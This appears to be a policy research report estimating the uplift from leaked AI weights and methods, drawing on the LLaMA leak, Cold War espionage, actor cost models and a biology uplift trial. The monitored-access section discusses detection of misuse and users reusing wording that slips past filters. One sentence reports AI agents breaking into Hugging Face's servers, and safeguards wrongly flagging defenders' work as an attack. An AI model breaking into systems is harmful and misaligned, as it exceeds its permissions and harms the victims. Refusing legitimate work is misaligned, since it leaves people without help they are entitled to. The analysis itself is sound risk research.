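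Leading developers gained very little from the leak, since they had comparable models or could train them. Approved researchers could already get the models from Meta. The leak mainly helped hobbyists, small companies and others with neither academic credentials nor a large budget. Training the largest model took Meta about three weeks on 2,048 A100 chips, or roughly a million GPU hours, which would cost about $2 million at $2 an hour.

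At first, using the weights took some technical skill and a good graphics card. Then the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software that ran the smallest model on a MacBook. In mid-March, researchers at Stanford University published Alpaca, a version of the same model that they had fine-tuned for less than $600 to follow instructions. Hobbyists soon repeated the fine-tuning on a single consumer graphics card. People who had no part in the leak had made the weights usable by anyone with a decent computer.

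The leak added less to what these users could do than it might seem, because EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B and the much larger BLOOM were already free to download. But Meta reported that LLaMA's 13-billion-weight version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of the size. The leak therefore made a known level of ability available on cheap hardware, where users could alter the model and nobody could cut off their access.

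Without the leak, ordinary users would have waited for a similar model until early May, when MosaicML released its open MPT-7B, or until July, when Meta made Llama 2 freely available. By that comparison, the leak gained them between two and four and a half months. This estimate could be too low if enthusiasm for the leaked model encouraged the later releases.

There is little evidence that the leak led to serious harm. In July 2023, the security company SlashNext reported that WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals for writing fraudulent emails, was based on GPT-J, an open model from 2021. If so, at least one seller to fraudsters had found an older model good enough.

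### Soviet nuclear espionage

Nobody has measured the LLaMA leak's effects with much rigour, so the better evidence on whether an actor can use leaked details comes from older technologies. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. The Soviet bomb was a copy of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet spies had sent home about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the original.

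Historians can't observe how the Soviet bomb project would have gone without spies, so they have estimated it from what Soviet science could do by itself. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Holloway wrote that, by the best estimates, the country would have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence. He pointed to its strong schools of physics and radiochemistry, its competent engineers, and its research on chain reactions between 1939 and 1941. Taken literally, his dates imply that intelligence saved between 16 and 40 months.

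Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), was less sure that the spies had saved any time. He left the question open because Soviet scientists did so much work repeatedly checking the stolen material and adapting it to their own conditions. But he accepted that espionage "surely saved much uncertainty". The project's leaders had reason to believe they would be executed if the first test failed, and having the design from two sources reassured them that it would work and wasn't disinformation.

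The range therefore runs from nothing to a little over three years, and its upper end is a historian's informed judgement. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* leans towards Holloway because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. That seems right, but it leaves open how much easier checking is. The paper also argues that the intelligence mattered even if it saved no time on average, because certainty removed the chance of a long delay. Stalin backed North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 partly because he believed Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the Americans from intervening.

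It is also hard to establish the baseline, which is what the actor would have known without the leak. Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project. The report left out the most sensitive details, but Gordin describes how Soviet engineers used it as a primer and as a checklist of problems to solve. Soviet spies supplied some of the same information and filled some of the report's gaps. An estimate that credited espionage with everything the Soviets learned from America would therefore be too high.

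On either historian's account, the Soviet Union was well inside the Goldilocks zone. Holloway attributed its success in using the intelligence to how advanced its scientists already were, which is also why he thought they would have needed only a few more years without it.

### East German industrial espionage

East Germany offers a better test because its spies left a record of almost everything they sent. The database of the Stasi, the East German security service, lists 189,725 items of scientific and technical information that informants in the West delivered between 1968 and 1989. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, a working paper later revised for publication, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) used each item's keywords to assign it to one or more of 16 industrial sectors. They then compared the flow of information with productivity, meaning the output a sector gets from a given amount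 of labour and capital.

For each sector, they related the items received over three years to the change in the productivity gap between West and East Germany over the next three. They allowed for lasting differences between sectors, events that affected every sector in a given year, patenting on both sides and the size of the gap at the start. They were therefore comparing each sector with itself at times when it received less information, which stood in for an East Germany without spies. An increase of one standard deviation, or 1.4 items per million euros of output, narrowed the gap by 6.9 percentage points on a logarithmic scale, which means the ratio of Western to Eastern productivity fell by about 6.7 per cent.

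In the published version, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimated that without the espionage, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. The working paper put East German productivity at about 35 per cent of the Western level in 1989, so it would have been about 30 per cent without the espionage. That is a modest gain for two decades of spying. Electronics was the Stasi's main target and accounted for 100,279 of the items, but Western productivity in that sector was still more than five times as high in 1989. The working paper estimated that it would have been more than six and a half times as high without the stolen information.

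The main doubt is that the Stasi chose where to spy. If it sent informants into sectors that were about to catch up anyway, the estimate would wrongly credit espionage. Glitz and Meyersson addressed this in two ways. Using informants who were already active in 1970, whose positions could not reflect later plans, they found an effect about a third larger than the main estimate. Using the times when productive informants stopped reporting, perhaps because they retired or lost their jobs, they found an effect about two and a half times as large as the main estimate. Both differences could be due to chance. If East German spying had also appeared to help 18 other developed countries catch up with West Germany, that would have suggested a coincidence, but they found no sign of this.

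These checks make the direction of the effect fairly convincing. Its size is less certain because the estimate relies on only 16 sectors and on East German statistics that an economist had to convert into Western terms decades later. If West German counter-intelligence was more active in fast-moving sectors, the second check would also exaggerate the effect.

The information helped most in sectors already close to the Western frontier, and relatively few high-quality items produced most of the gains. The gains also took time to appear, since Glitz and Meyersson estimated a smaller effect when they looked at single years. Factories could ask for what they needed, and an actor that knows what it is missing can absorb far more than one that takes whatever its spies happen to find. In November 1986, the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena applied for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip,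 and by September 1988 the Stasi had delivered a sample and manufacturing technology that partly met the request.

Stealing research may also weaken a country's ability to use it. Glitz and Meyersson found that espionage tended to displace East Germany's own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis judged the whole programme a failure, because it drained resources from original work and its secrecy clashed with the openness science needs. The productivity figures are evidence against calling it a failure overall, but they end in 1989, and a country that had kept stealing instead of doing research might have found later discoveries harder to use.

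### The victim's loss and the thief's gain

A victim's losses don't necessarily show how much the thief gained. Kao and Tadepalli studied 164 publicly known cases of economic espionage against American firms, 80 per cent of which benefited China. Revenue and research spending at the targeted firms fell by roughly 40 per cent within five years. Firms where the attempt failed showed no such decline. In one failed attempt, a technical director at the paint company Valspar downloaded trade secrets but was arrested before he could deliver them.

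American exports in the targeted sectors also fell by 40 per cent over ten years. But Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that Chinese exporters had taken a larger share of the world market, and total world exports in these sectors fell by 10 per cent. The trade results are weaker than those for firms because Chinese exports rose even in sectors where the spying had failed, so it is hard to tell what would have happened without successful spying. The study also covers only cases that came to light, and a thief could gain in its home market without exporting more. Even so, a leak that ruins its owner may help the recipient much less, so the owner's losses are not a measure of uplift.

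### Secret patents in the Second World War

The reverse experiment is to withhold details and see who fails to build on them. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber. It lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945, so an invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one filed in 1945 for only a few months. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses this difference to estimate how longer secrecy affected later invention.

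Gross compared how secret patents fared against public ones in the same technical class and filing year, and tested whether the difference changed between 1940 and 1945. He used inventions with short periods of secrecy to estimate what would have happened to those with long ones. A simple comparison of secret and public patents would have been misleading because the office had picked out important inventions, and secret patents went on to receive more than one and a half times as many citations as the typical patent of the same type and year.

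Across all the patents, the length of secrecy made no detectable difference to whether anyone later cited them. But among inventors and firms without wartime research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited than those from 1940, which stayed secret longer. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left public showed no such pattern. The shortfall in citations to the older patents was concentrated in inventions filed three to four years after the original and then faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed follow-on work without the ideas being permanently lost.

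The reason contractors' patents were different is uncertain. Contractors could ask for permission to share secret inventions with suppliers, so some of the people best placed to build on the work may have known about it all along. If so, the result fits the Goldilocks zone quite well, because a secrecy order can only hold back people who would otherwise have learned something they could use.

Gross also tested whether the secrets stayed out of public view. He took 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the titles of patents filed during the war and traced them through later patents and Google's digitised books. Words from secret patents were no more common than words from public ones until 1945, when their use jumped and stayed high. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, but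 the gap between them and terms from public patents had closed by 1949.

The main doubt about the citation result is that it comes from a subgroup. Officials may also have changed their standards during the war, although Gross found little sign of it. Patents only began to list citations in 1947, so the earliest follow-on inventions are missing. The evidence on words is firmer. It shows that the American public did not read about the inventions, but it can't show what foreign governments knew. The Manhattan Project, whose patents Gross left out of his study, is a good example of the difference, since it kept its existence from the American public while Soviet spies were copying its designs.

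### What carries over to AI

Stolen know-how helps most when the thief is already close behind, and this is the historical pattern most likely to hold for AI. Soviet physicists and the stronger East German industries gained because they had laboratories, trained staff and a clear idea of what they lacked. A company or state that trains its own large models is in a similar position to use a stolen algorithmic insight. None of the historical studies covers criminals or small groups, so they provide no direct evidence on how such actors would use one. BSE's *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary of the East German research, notes that a planned economy under a trade embargo differs from most economies today, but suggests that the results may apply better to countries with strong central governments, such as China and Russia.

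*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spying will matter most if progress in AI depends on simple, abstract ideas. If progress comes mainly from making models larger with known methods, a thief who can't match the leader's computing power has less to gain. But stolen ideas can weaken controls on hardware. The Allies' control of good uranium ore might have delayed the Soviet bomb for much longer if spies had not supplied a plutonium design. Similarly, a leaked method that halves the compute needed for a model partly undoes a restriction on chip sales.

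Checking a stolen detail should be easier in AI than it was in the Soviet bomb project. That project had to build reactors and produce plutonium before it could test its copy, whereas an AI team can try many training methods on a small model within days. Gordin's suggestion that checking might use up all the time saved is therefore less likely to apply to AI. It could still hold for methods that help only in very large runs, where each test costs millions of dollars.

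History is a much worse guide to stolen weights, because weights need only computers, which the thief can rent. A bomb design was useless without plutonium, as was the chip technology that reached Carl Zeiss Jena without a factory. The LLaMA leak is a closer comparison than any of the older cases. Within weeks, volunteers had written the software that ordinary users needed, so using the weights took much less skill.

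AI may lower that barrier further by supplying the missing skill. A team that would once have needed an experienced engineer to get unfamiliar training code running can now ask a model to adapt and debug it. How much this helps depends on the task, and the model doesn't provide chips or data. But the lower edge of the Goldilocks zone can move even when nothing new has leaked, so an actor that couldn't use a detail last year may be able to use an old copy of it now.

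## Rational actors and malicious actors

An actor that could use a leaked detail may still decide that the project isn't worth doing. A fraud gang will drop a scheme that costs more than it brings in, while a group that wants to kill people may spend money it knows it won't recover. The same leak can therefore lead one actor to start a project and make no difference to another, even if the two are equally skilled.

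Here, a *rational actor* seeks a gain, takes the route that needs the fewest resources, and stops when those resources are worth more than the gain. A *malicious actor* values the harm itself and may spend more resources on causing it than any gain would justify.

### Where the distinction comes from

Both types of actor come from research on computer systems whose users don't trust one another. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) describes a system for people, such as students in a dormitory, who store backups of each other's files. Everyone benefits, but each student could save disk space by quietly discarding other people's data.

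The BAR model sorts the participating computers into three classes: Byzantine, altruistic and rational. Byzantine computers may break the rules in any way and for any reason. Altruistic computers follow the rules even when they would gain by breaking them. Rational computers break the rules if and only if doing so leaves them better off after costs such as storage, electricity and the risk of a fine.

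Rational and Byzantine participants call for different defences. If a designer makes cheating unprofitable, for instance by refusing service to computers that don't respond, any number of rational participants will behave. Incentives don't work on Byzantine participants, so the system has to survive whatever they do, which is possible only if there are few of them. The backup system allowed for at most (*n* − 2)/3 Byzantine computers among *n* participants, or three out of eleven.

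Cryptographers made a similar distinction for protocols in which several parties compute something together without revealing their private data. Lysyanskaya and Triandopoulos, in *Rationality and Adversarial Behavior in Multi-Party Computation*, assumed that no party was honest and each was either rational or adversarial. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* suggests that rational behaviour may be easier to handle than malicious behaviour. In *Rational Secret Sharing over an Asynchronous Broadcast Channel with Information Theoretic Security* (2011), a malicious player ignores her own payoffs and wants only to disrupt the game.

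Computer scientists have acknowledged from the start that the labels "rational" and "malicious" overlap. Aiyer and colleagues wrote that a Byzantine computer might be pursuing some unknown goal, such as harming the system's users. *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (Reynouard, Laraki and Gorelkina, 2024) makes the same point in a footnote, and reserves the word "rational" for parties that maximise their direct payoff from the game. A malicious actor can therefore choose sensibly how to pursue its goal. A terrorist who compares two weapons and picks the one that is deadlier for its price is reasoning much like a fraudster who compares two kits for sending scam emails.

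The labels also have more to do with what a defender can rely on than with anyone's state of mind. In the backup system, selfish computers that colluded counted as Byzantine because the designers' assumptions about incentives no longer covered them. For the same reason, an analyst who doesn't know what an actor wants can't assume that a poor return will deter it.

### When each type will try

A rational actor tries if the expected gain exceeds the cost:

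*p* × *G* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance of success as the actor sees it, *G* is the gain from success, and *C* is the cost of the cheapest route. A malicious actor may try whenever it can afford to:

*C* ≤ *B*

*B* is the amount the actor is able and willing to spend on the project. An actor that can afford a project might still prefer another.

Suppose a criminal group believes a project has a 25 per cent chance of bringing in $8 million, so the expected gain is $2 million. The project needs a capable AI model that would cost $5 million to build, so the group doesn't pursue it. Then a leaked training recipe cuts the cost to $1.5 million. The project now has an expected profit of $500,000, and the group goes ahead.

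Now suppose a $50,000 substitute, such as a fine-tuned open-weight model, would already have worked just as well. The group would have started before the leak, with an expected profit of $1.95 million, and would have no use for the recipe. The leak would not affect the project, even though it cuts the cost of building the model by $3.5 million.

A substitute can be the better choice even though it is rarely as good as the real thing. If the cheap model gave only half the chance of success, the expected gain would be $1 million and the expected profit $950,000, still more than the $500,000 the group could expect if it used the recipe. The group would choose the recipe only if it brought the cost of building the model below $1.05 million. When routes differ in quality, a rational actor picks the one with the largest expected profit, which may not be the cheapest.

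The recipe would not help an extremist group with $300,000, because the group still could not afford the project if the cost fell from $5 million to $1.5 million. But if the weights of a suitable model leak and the project then costs $100,000, the group can afford three attempts. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27 per cent.

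| Route | Cost | Criminal group with an expected gain of $2 million | Extremist group with $300,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build the model from scratch | $5 million | Stays out | Can't afford it |
| Use the leaked recipe | $1.5 million | Tries, for an expected profit of $500,000 | Can't afford it |
| Use the leaked weights | $100,000 | Tries, for an expected profit of $1.9 million | Can try three times |
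| Use an equally good substitute | $50,000 | Was already trying, for an expected profit of $1.95 million | Was already able to try, if the substitute suited its purpose |

The condition in the last cell matters because a model that writes convincing scam emails may give a fraudster everything they need without helping the extremists.

Rational actors also have limited budgets, but they can finance a profitable project more easily because partners will invest for a share of the proceeds. Extremists can't offer backers a financial return, so a shortage of money is more likely to stop them.

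Both rules have sharp thresholds. A detail that cuts the cost from $5 million to $2.1 million doesn't change the criminal group's decision, while one that cuts it from $2.1 million to $1.9 million leads the group to attempt the project. In a large population of actors with different budgets and expected gains, almost any reduction in cost will lead someone to make an attempt. How many do so depends on how many were just short of the threshold, which is much harder to find out than the size of the reduction.

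### How terrorists and criminals choose methods

Terrorists could often afford methods they don't use. RANE's *Al Qaeda and the Threat of Chemical and Biological Weapons* (2004), a commercial analysis, compares the 1995 Tokyo subway attack with the 2004 Madrid train bombings. The Madrid bombs cost an estimated $10,000 to make and killed 191 people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent far more on chemical and biological weapons, and its Tokyo attack killed 12. The comparison is a little unfair to the cult's method because it sets the cost of one set of bombs against that of a whole research programme, but the gap is very large. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US military academy at West Point, points out that Aum had scientific knowledge and considerable money and still failed to build true weapons of mass destruction.

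A group that wanted only to kill as many people as possible per dollar would usually have chosen explosives. Explosives are its available substitute, like the fraudster's $50,000 one, so a leaked AI detail matters only if it makes some other method more attractive than explosives.

Some groups care about the method itself. According to Harmouch (2026), al-Qaeda's leaders saw acquiring chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as an obligation, and Osama bin Laden called it a religious duty. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* describes a manuscript, supposedly by a member of al-Qaeda's ruling council, on the group's internal debates, in which the initial view was that such weapons would deter the United States and raise the group's standing. If the manuscript is genuine, al-Qaeda also wanted these weapons partly for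 the practical benefits of having them, so neither "rational" nor "malicious" quite describes its motives.

Even a project that a group considers an obligation may get little money. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reports that al-Qaeda started its anthrax programme in May 1999 with only $2,000 to $4,000. The 9/11 Commission estimated that the September 11 attacks cost $400,000 to $500,000, so al-Qaeda could clearly have spent more on anthrax. The *B* in the malicious actor's rule is therefore what the actor will commit to one method, which may be a tiny part of what it has.

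Al-Qaeda's problems went beyond money. An internal memo shows that the group's own weapons researcher felt he knew too little about nuclear weapons and asked his superiors whether he could get more information. The Combating Terrorism Center also recounts that Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy, boasted to the journalist Hamid Mir that $30 million would buy "suitcase" nuclear weapons on the black market, but the memo is more revealing.

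Groups also drop methods that disappoint them. According to CTC Sentinel, al-Qaeda in Iraq carried out a series of crude chemical attacks between late 2006 and mid-2007. The bombers added chlorine to ordinary explosives, but the explosives seem to have caused most of the deaths. The group kept using conventional bombs long after the chlorine attacks ended.

Criminals seem just as willing to settle for what works. If SlashNext was right, the makers of WormGPT sold fraudsters a two-year-old open model. The criminals Shevlane and Dafoe describe, who faked a chief executive's voice on the phone, only needed an imitation good enough to fool one listener.

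All this evidence underrepresents methods that actors considered and rejected because, unlike attacks and products, those decisions usually leave no record. The terrorism cases also date from before AI models could give much technical help, so they show how terrorist groups chose when the harder methods were very likely to fail.

### Monitored access as a substitute

Many people who want to use a closed model don't need its weights, because the developer will rent them access. Rethink Priorities compared OpenAI's 2022 price of $4,000 for 150 million words from GPT-3 with the cost of generating them privately on BLOOM. OpenAI's customers needed almost no skill. Running BLOOM cost only $240 in computing, but setting it up took a top computer science graduate roughly three months. At a salary of $100,000 a year, the private option would have cost about $25,000, or six times as much, and would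 have become cheaper only above about a billion words. Below that volume, an ordinary user had no financial reason to obtain the weights, let alone replicate the model.

Someone who has to hide risks being caught when using a developer's service, because the developer can see how customers use it. CBS News reported in 2026 that Anthropic had found people using its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and had banned and reported the accounts. A developer can't see how someone uses a model that runs on their own hardware.

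The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, define *covert adversaries* as actors who are willing to cheat but anxious not to get caught. They think this describes many people in business, politics and diplomacy. Their protocols guarantee a minimum chance of detecting any attempt to cheat, called the *deterrence factor*. It is one half in their basic protocol, and extra checking can raise it to nine tenths.

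The risk of getting caught adds a term to the rational actor's rule:

*p* × *G* > *C* + *d* × *L*

Here *d* is the chance of getting caught and *L* is the resulting loss. Suppose a fraudster expects to gain $200,000 from 150 million words of text and would lose $500,000 if caught. If using the developer's service carries a 50 per cent chance of getting caught, it costs $4,000 plus an expected loss of $250,000, so the fraudster does not attempt the fraud. If the fraudster runs the model on private hardware, with a 5 per cent chance of getting caught, the total is about $50,000 and the fraud is worthwhile. Leaked weights would therefore lead this fraudster to go ahead, even though they could already have rented an equally good model for $4,000.

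This reasoning works less well for a malicious actor. Somebody who expects to die in an attack, or doesn't mind going to prison, has little to lose by getting caught. But monitoring can still stop the attack, because a ban cuts off their access to the model and a report to the police may lead to an arrest before anyone gets hurt.

The protection this gives depends on a detection rate that nobody knows. If each harmful request had a 1 per cent chance of exposing the user, someone who made 200 requests would have an 87 per cent chance of being exposed. This assumes that the chances are independent, which they may not be, because someone who finds wording that the filters miss can reuse it. Aumann and Lindell could prove their deterrence factor mathematically, but a developer can count only the misuse it has found, so it can't calculate what share it detects.

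Wanting to avoid monitoring doesn't prove bad intentions. Rethink Priorities found that demand for direct access to weights continued even though customers could use and fine-tune GPT-3 through OpenAI's service. For instance, researchers who study a model's internal workings need its weights. CBS News reported that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models in its investigation because the safeguards on leading closed models had wrongly flagged its work as an attack.

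### What an announcement changes

The *p* in the rational actor's rule is a belief, so news can change it. Suppose the criminal group at first puts its chance of success at only 10 per cent. Its expected gain is then $800,000, so it would stay out even if the leaked recipe cut the cost to $1.5 million. If a developer then announces that a similar approach works, the group may raise its estimate to 25 per cent and its expected gain to $2 million. That would justify spending $1.5 million with the recipe, but not $5 million without it. In this example, the group would go ahead only if it had the recipe and had heard the announcement.

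The best evidence that announcements matter comes from GPT-3. Rethink Priorities ranked publicity about its abilities as the biggest spur to similar models, ahead of donated computing power and free software for training. Cottier guessed that GPT-3 brought forward DeepMind's and Google's work by about six months, based on how unexpectedly large the model was, the excitement around it and comments from three researchers. One of them, at DeepMind, told him that GPT-3 had given the company's existing plans an "organizational push". Cottier couldn't separate the effect of the published paper from that of inside knowledge or later publicity.

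OpenAI had written the GPT-3 paper in a way meant to avoid hype, and attention surged only later, when people with access to the model began posting demonstrations on Twitter. People therefore became more interested after seeing what the model could do, without learning anything new about how OpenAI had built it. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, had made a similar point about GPT-2 in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), writing that the hard part of developing a technology is generally showing that a problem can be solved at all.

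Cottier studied technology companies, and there is no comparable ranking for people who intend harm. But one document shows publicity affecting a malicious group. In an April 1999 message quoted by the Combating Terrorism Center, al-Zawahiri told al-Qaeda's military commander that the group had become aware of biological weapons only when its enemies repeatedly expressed concern that such weapons were simple to make from easily available materials. The warnings led the group to consider these weapons without making them any cheaper.

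The warnings may not have increased the harm al-Qaeda did. Its anthrax programme isn't known to have produced a usable weapon, and anybody working on it had less time to work on bombs. Public warnings also reach defenders. Howard had been warning about the misuse of language models, but found that the wider community took notice only after OpenAI showed what GPT-2 could do.

An estimate of uplift should therefore separate the effect of learning that an approach works from the effect of learning the method. It should attribute the first effect to a leak only to the extent that people learned from the leak that the approach works. That knowledge may reach many people who could never use the method.

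### The argument from the worst 1 per cent

In 2021, EleutherAI defended its plan to build and release a model like GPT-3. It argued that OpenAI's paper had already done more than 99 per cent of the damage by showing how simple such a model was to build. It also expected the harm to be *heavy-tailed*, with the most dangerous 1 per cent of actors probably causing more than 99 per cent of the damage. Because well-funded actors could build their own models, EleutherAI thought it futile to keep the technology from them and better to let everyone else study and use it.

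Howard had made a similar argument about GPT-2. He estimated that replicating it in a month would take about $50,000 of rented computing, or $100,000 with trial and error. A foreign power trying to influence an election could easily pay that, but many of the small organisations that might help resist it could not. His conclusion was less certain than EleutherAI's: he said he didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model.

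The claim that harm is heavy-tailed is plausible. The September 11 attacks killed almost 3,000 people, far more than nearly any other terrorist attack. But EleutherAI presented no data for the 99 per cent figure, and its conclusion also requires the most harmful actors to be the ones who can afford to build a model. That may be true of state propaganda, but it is much less true of terrorism. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and did comparatively little harm, while the September 11 attacks did far more harm and cost less than Cottier's lowest estimate for replicating GPT-3.

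EleutherAI was also too confident about who could replicate GPT-3. It was right about rich companies, but it wrote that if volunteers with donated computing power could do it, "just about anyone can". Its own largest model fell well short of GPT-3's size, and Rethink Priorities was 85 per cent confident that, in the two years after GPT-3's publication, the only publicly known models like it came from companies with more than $10 million and a focus on machine learning, sometimes in partnership with universities or state bodies.

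Withholding a model can still be useful even if the 99 per cent figure is correct. Suppose 1,000 actors would together cause $10 billion of expected harm, $9.9 billion of it from the worst ten. If withholding the model stopped the other 990 and had no effect on the worst ten, it would prevent $100 million of harm, or 1 per cent of the total. If it also reduced the harm from the worst ten by 2 per cent, by delaying them or raising their costs, it would prevent another $198 million. The more the harm is concentrated among the worst actors, the more a small effect on them matters. EleutherAI's conclusion therefore depends on that effect being almost exactly zero.

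A release could also change which actors are in the worst 1 per cent. In this example, the worst ten actors cause an average of $990 million of harm each. If released weights gave each of the other 990 a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing that much, expected harm would rise by about $980 million. The extremist group with $300,000 is the sort of actor that a release could make this harmful.

Shevlane and Dafoe had already answered the general form of this argument in 2020, when they warned against judging by the most capable actors and wrote that the population of wrongdoers should be looked at "in its totality". If this only means that minor wrongdoers are numerous, it doesn't answer EleutherAI, because 1,000 petty frauds may do less damage than one large attack. The reply is stronger when each actor counts in proportion to the harm it could do:

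added harm = the sum, over all actors, of (change in the chance of success × harm from success)

EleutherAI in effect assumes that the change is zero for every actor with a large potential for harm. Shevlane and Dafoe advise checking every actor on the list. Nobody has the data to calculate this sum precisely, but it at least shows where the two sides disagree.

EleutherAI was confident that releasing a model of GPT-3's size wouldn't be catastrophic, because GPT-3 already existed and there had been no disaster. It said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, since no one could know what such a system might do. People who repeat EleutherAI's argument may overlook that it applies only to abilities others already have, and so doesn't support releasing the weights of a model that has no equal.

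### What a replication by researchers shows

The students who replicated GPT-2 showed that two people with their skills and resources could do it. They intended the result to apply to malicious actors, but an analyst who uses it that way has to ask how similar a malicious actor's circumstances are to the students'.

An actor that has to hide will more often pay full price for computing power than an open project will. The students used computing power from a Google programme that supports research, and the cloud company CoreWeave gave EleutherAI free use of its chips because it wanted to test the hardware. A criminal could lie to get such support, but that won't always work. An actor that has to hide also can't advertise for volunteers or ask other researchers for advice as freely as an open project can.

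The students also had a different motive from a malicious actor's. They would have made their point about publication even if their model had never earned any money. A propagandist would have compared the cost of a replica with the cost of hiring people to write, and EleutherAI described troll farms as cheap and easy to run. A replication provides evidence about *C*, the cost in the entry rules, but not about what a malicious actor would gain, how much it would spend or which other methods it has.

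A replication can also make the task look more expensive than it would be for a malicious actor, because researchers try to match the original model's test scores, while a harmful project may need only one of its abilities. If the researchers publish their copy, everyone else can skip the work, and it then hardly matters whether a malicious actor could have built the model alone.

EleutherAI tried to replicate GPT-3 but didn't reach its size, mainly because it couldn't get enough chips. One of the project's leaders estimated a 40 to 50 per cent chance that the team already had the necessary skill, though Cottier thought this estimate too high. A state with its own data centres would not have faced the chip shortage, so EleutherAI's failure is poor evidence that such a state would have failed too.

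## From a better model to a more advanced harmful project

An actor with the motive, money and skill to exploit a leaked detail gets a better AI model, or the same model sooner. This speeds up the harmful project only if the model helps with it. The detail's effect on the model and the model's effect on the project need separate estimates, because one can be large while the other is close to zero.

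### A chain with two links

If the result of interest is the project's chance of success, the two effects multiply:

uplift from the detail = *a* × *b*

Here *a* is how much the detail raises the actor's chance of having the better model in time to use it, and *b* is how much the better model raises the project's chance of success compared with whatever the actor would otherwise use.

Suppose a leaked recipe raises a group's chance of having a better model from 20 to 70 per cent, and having that model would raise its chance of completing the project from 6 to 8 per cent. The uplift is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, or one percentage point. The leak more than triples the group's chance of having the better model, but the group's overall chance of completing the project rises only from 6.4 to 7.4 per cent.

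The first effect, *a*, is near zero if the group can already download an equally good model. The second, *b*, is near zero if the group is waiting for something no model can supply, such as materials, or if its current model is already good enough.

Both numbers have to apply to the same actor. A training recipe may raise *a* most for a company with its own chips, while a better model may raise *b* most for amateurs who have no experts to ask. Multiplying the company's *a* by the amateurs' *b* would then overstate the uplift for both.

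Replication costs and the lag of open-weight models are evidence about *a*. To estimate *b*, an analyst needs to know what people can do with a model that they couldn't do without it. Developers mostly test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, but a model that can pass a biology exam may not help a beginner much in a laboratory.

### How an uplift trial works

An *uplift trial* directly measures how much a model helps people with a task. Researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds and randomly assign them to two groups that attempt the same task. Only one group gets the model, and the other is the *control group*. People who choose to use AI may be keener or more skilled than those who don't, but with enough participants, random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly between the groups. The model is then the most likely explanation for a large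 gap in results.

Researchers often report that gap as a ratio. Doubling the success rate adds one percentage point if the rate starts at 1 per cent, but 40 points if it starts at 40 per cent. Since *b* is a difference, a ratio is useful only alongside the control group's success rate.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they choose harmless tasks that call for similar skills. The result also depends on how well the participants use the model, and a determined criminal might use it better or worse.

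### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in biology. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks meant to represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The control group of 76 could use the internet, but the researchers blocked AI tools. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

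Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI users did better in four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent of the control group. Even that gap fell just short of statistical significance when the researchers counted everyone enrolled.

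Because so few people finished, the researchers later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence, the estimated ratio was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Applying that ratio to the control group's 6.6 per cent success rate gives about 8.7 per cent with AI, with an interval from 4.5 to 15.5 per cent. The best estimate of *b* is then about two percentage points, and a small negative value is possible. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, which is a reason to give it less weight than the main result.

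AI seems to have helped people get started more than it helped them finish. The researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and 21 of those steps were each reached by a larger share of the AI group. In the cell-growing task, the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, describes a positive but not statistically significant trend.

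### What the trial does and doesn't rule out

The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of the control group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core sequence. They overestimated both the novices' ability and how much AI would help.

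The trial is much weaker evidence that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had little statistical power. They calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

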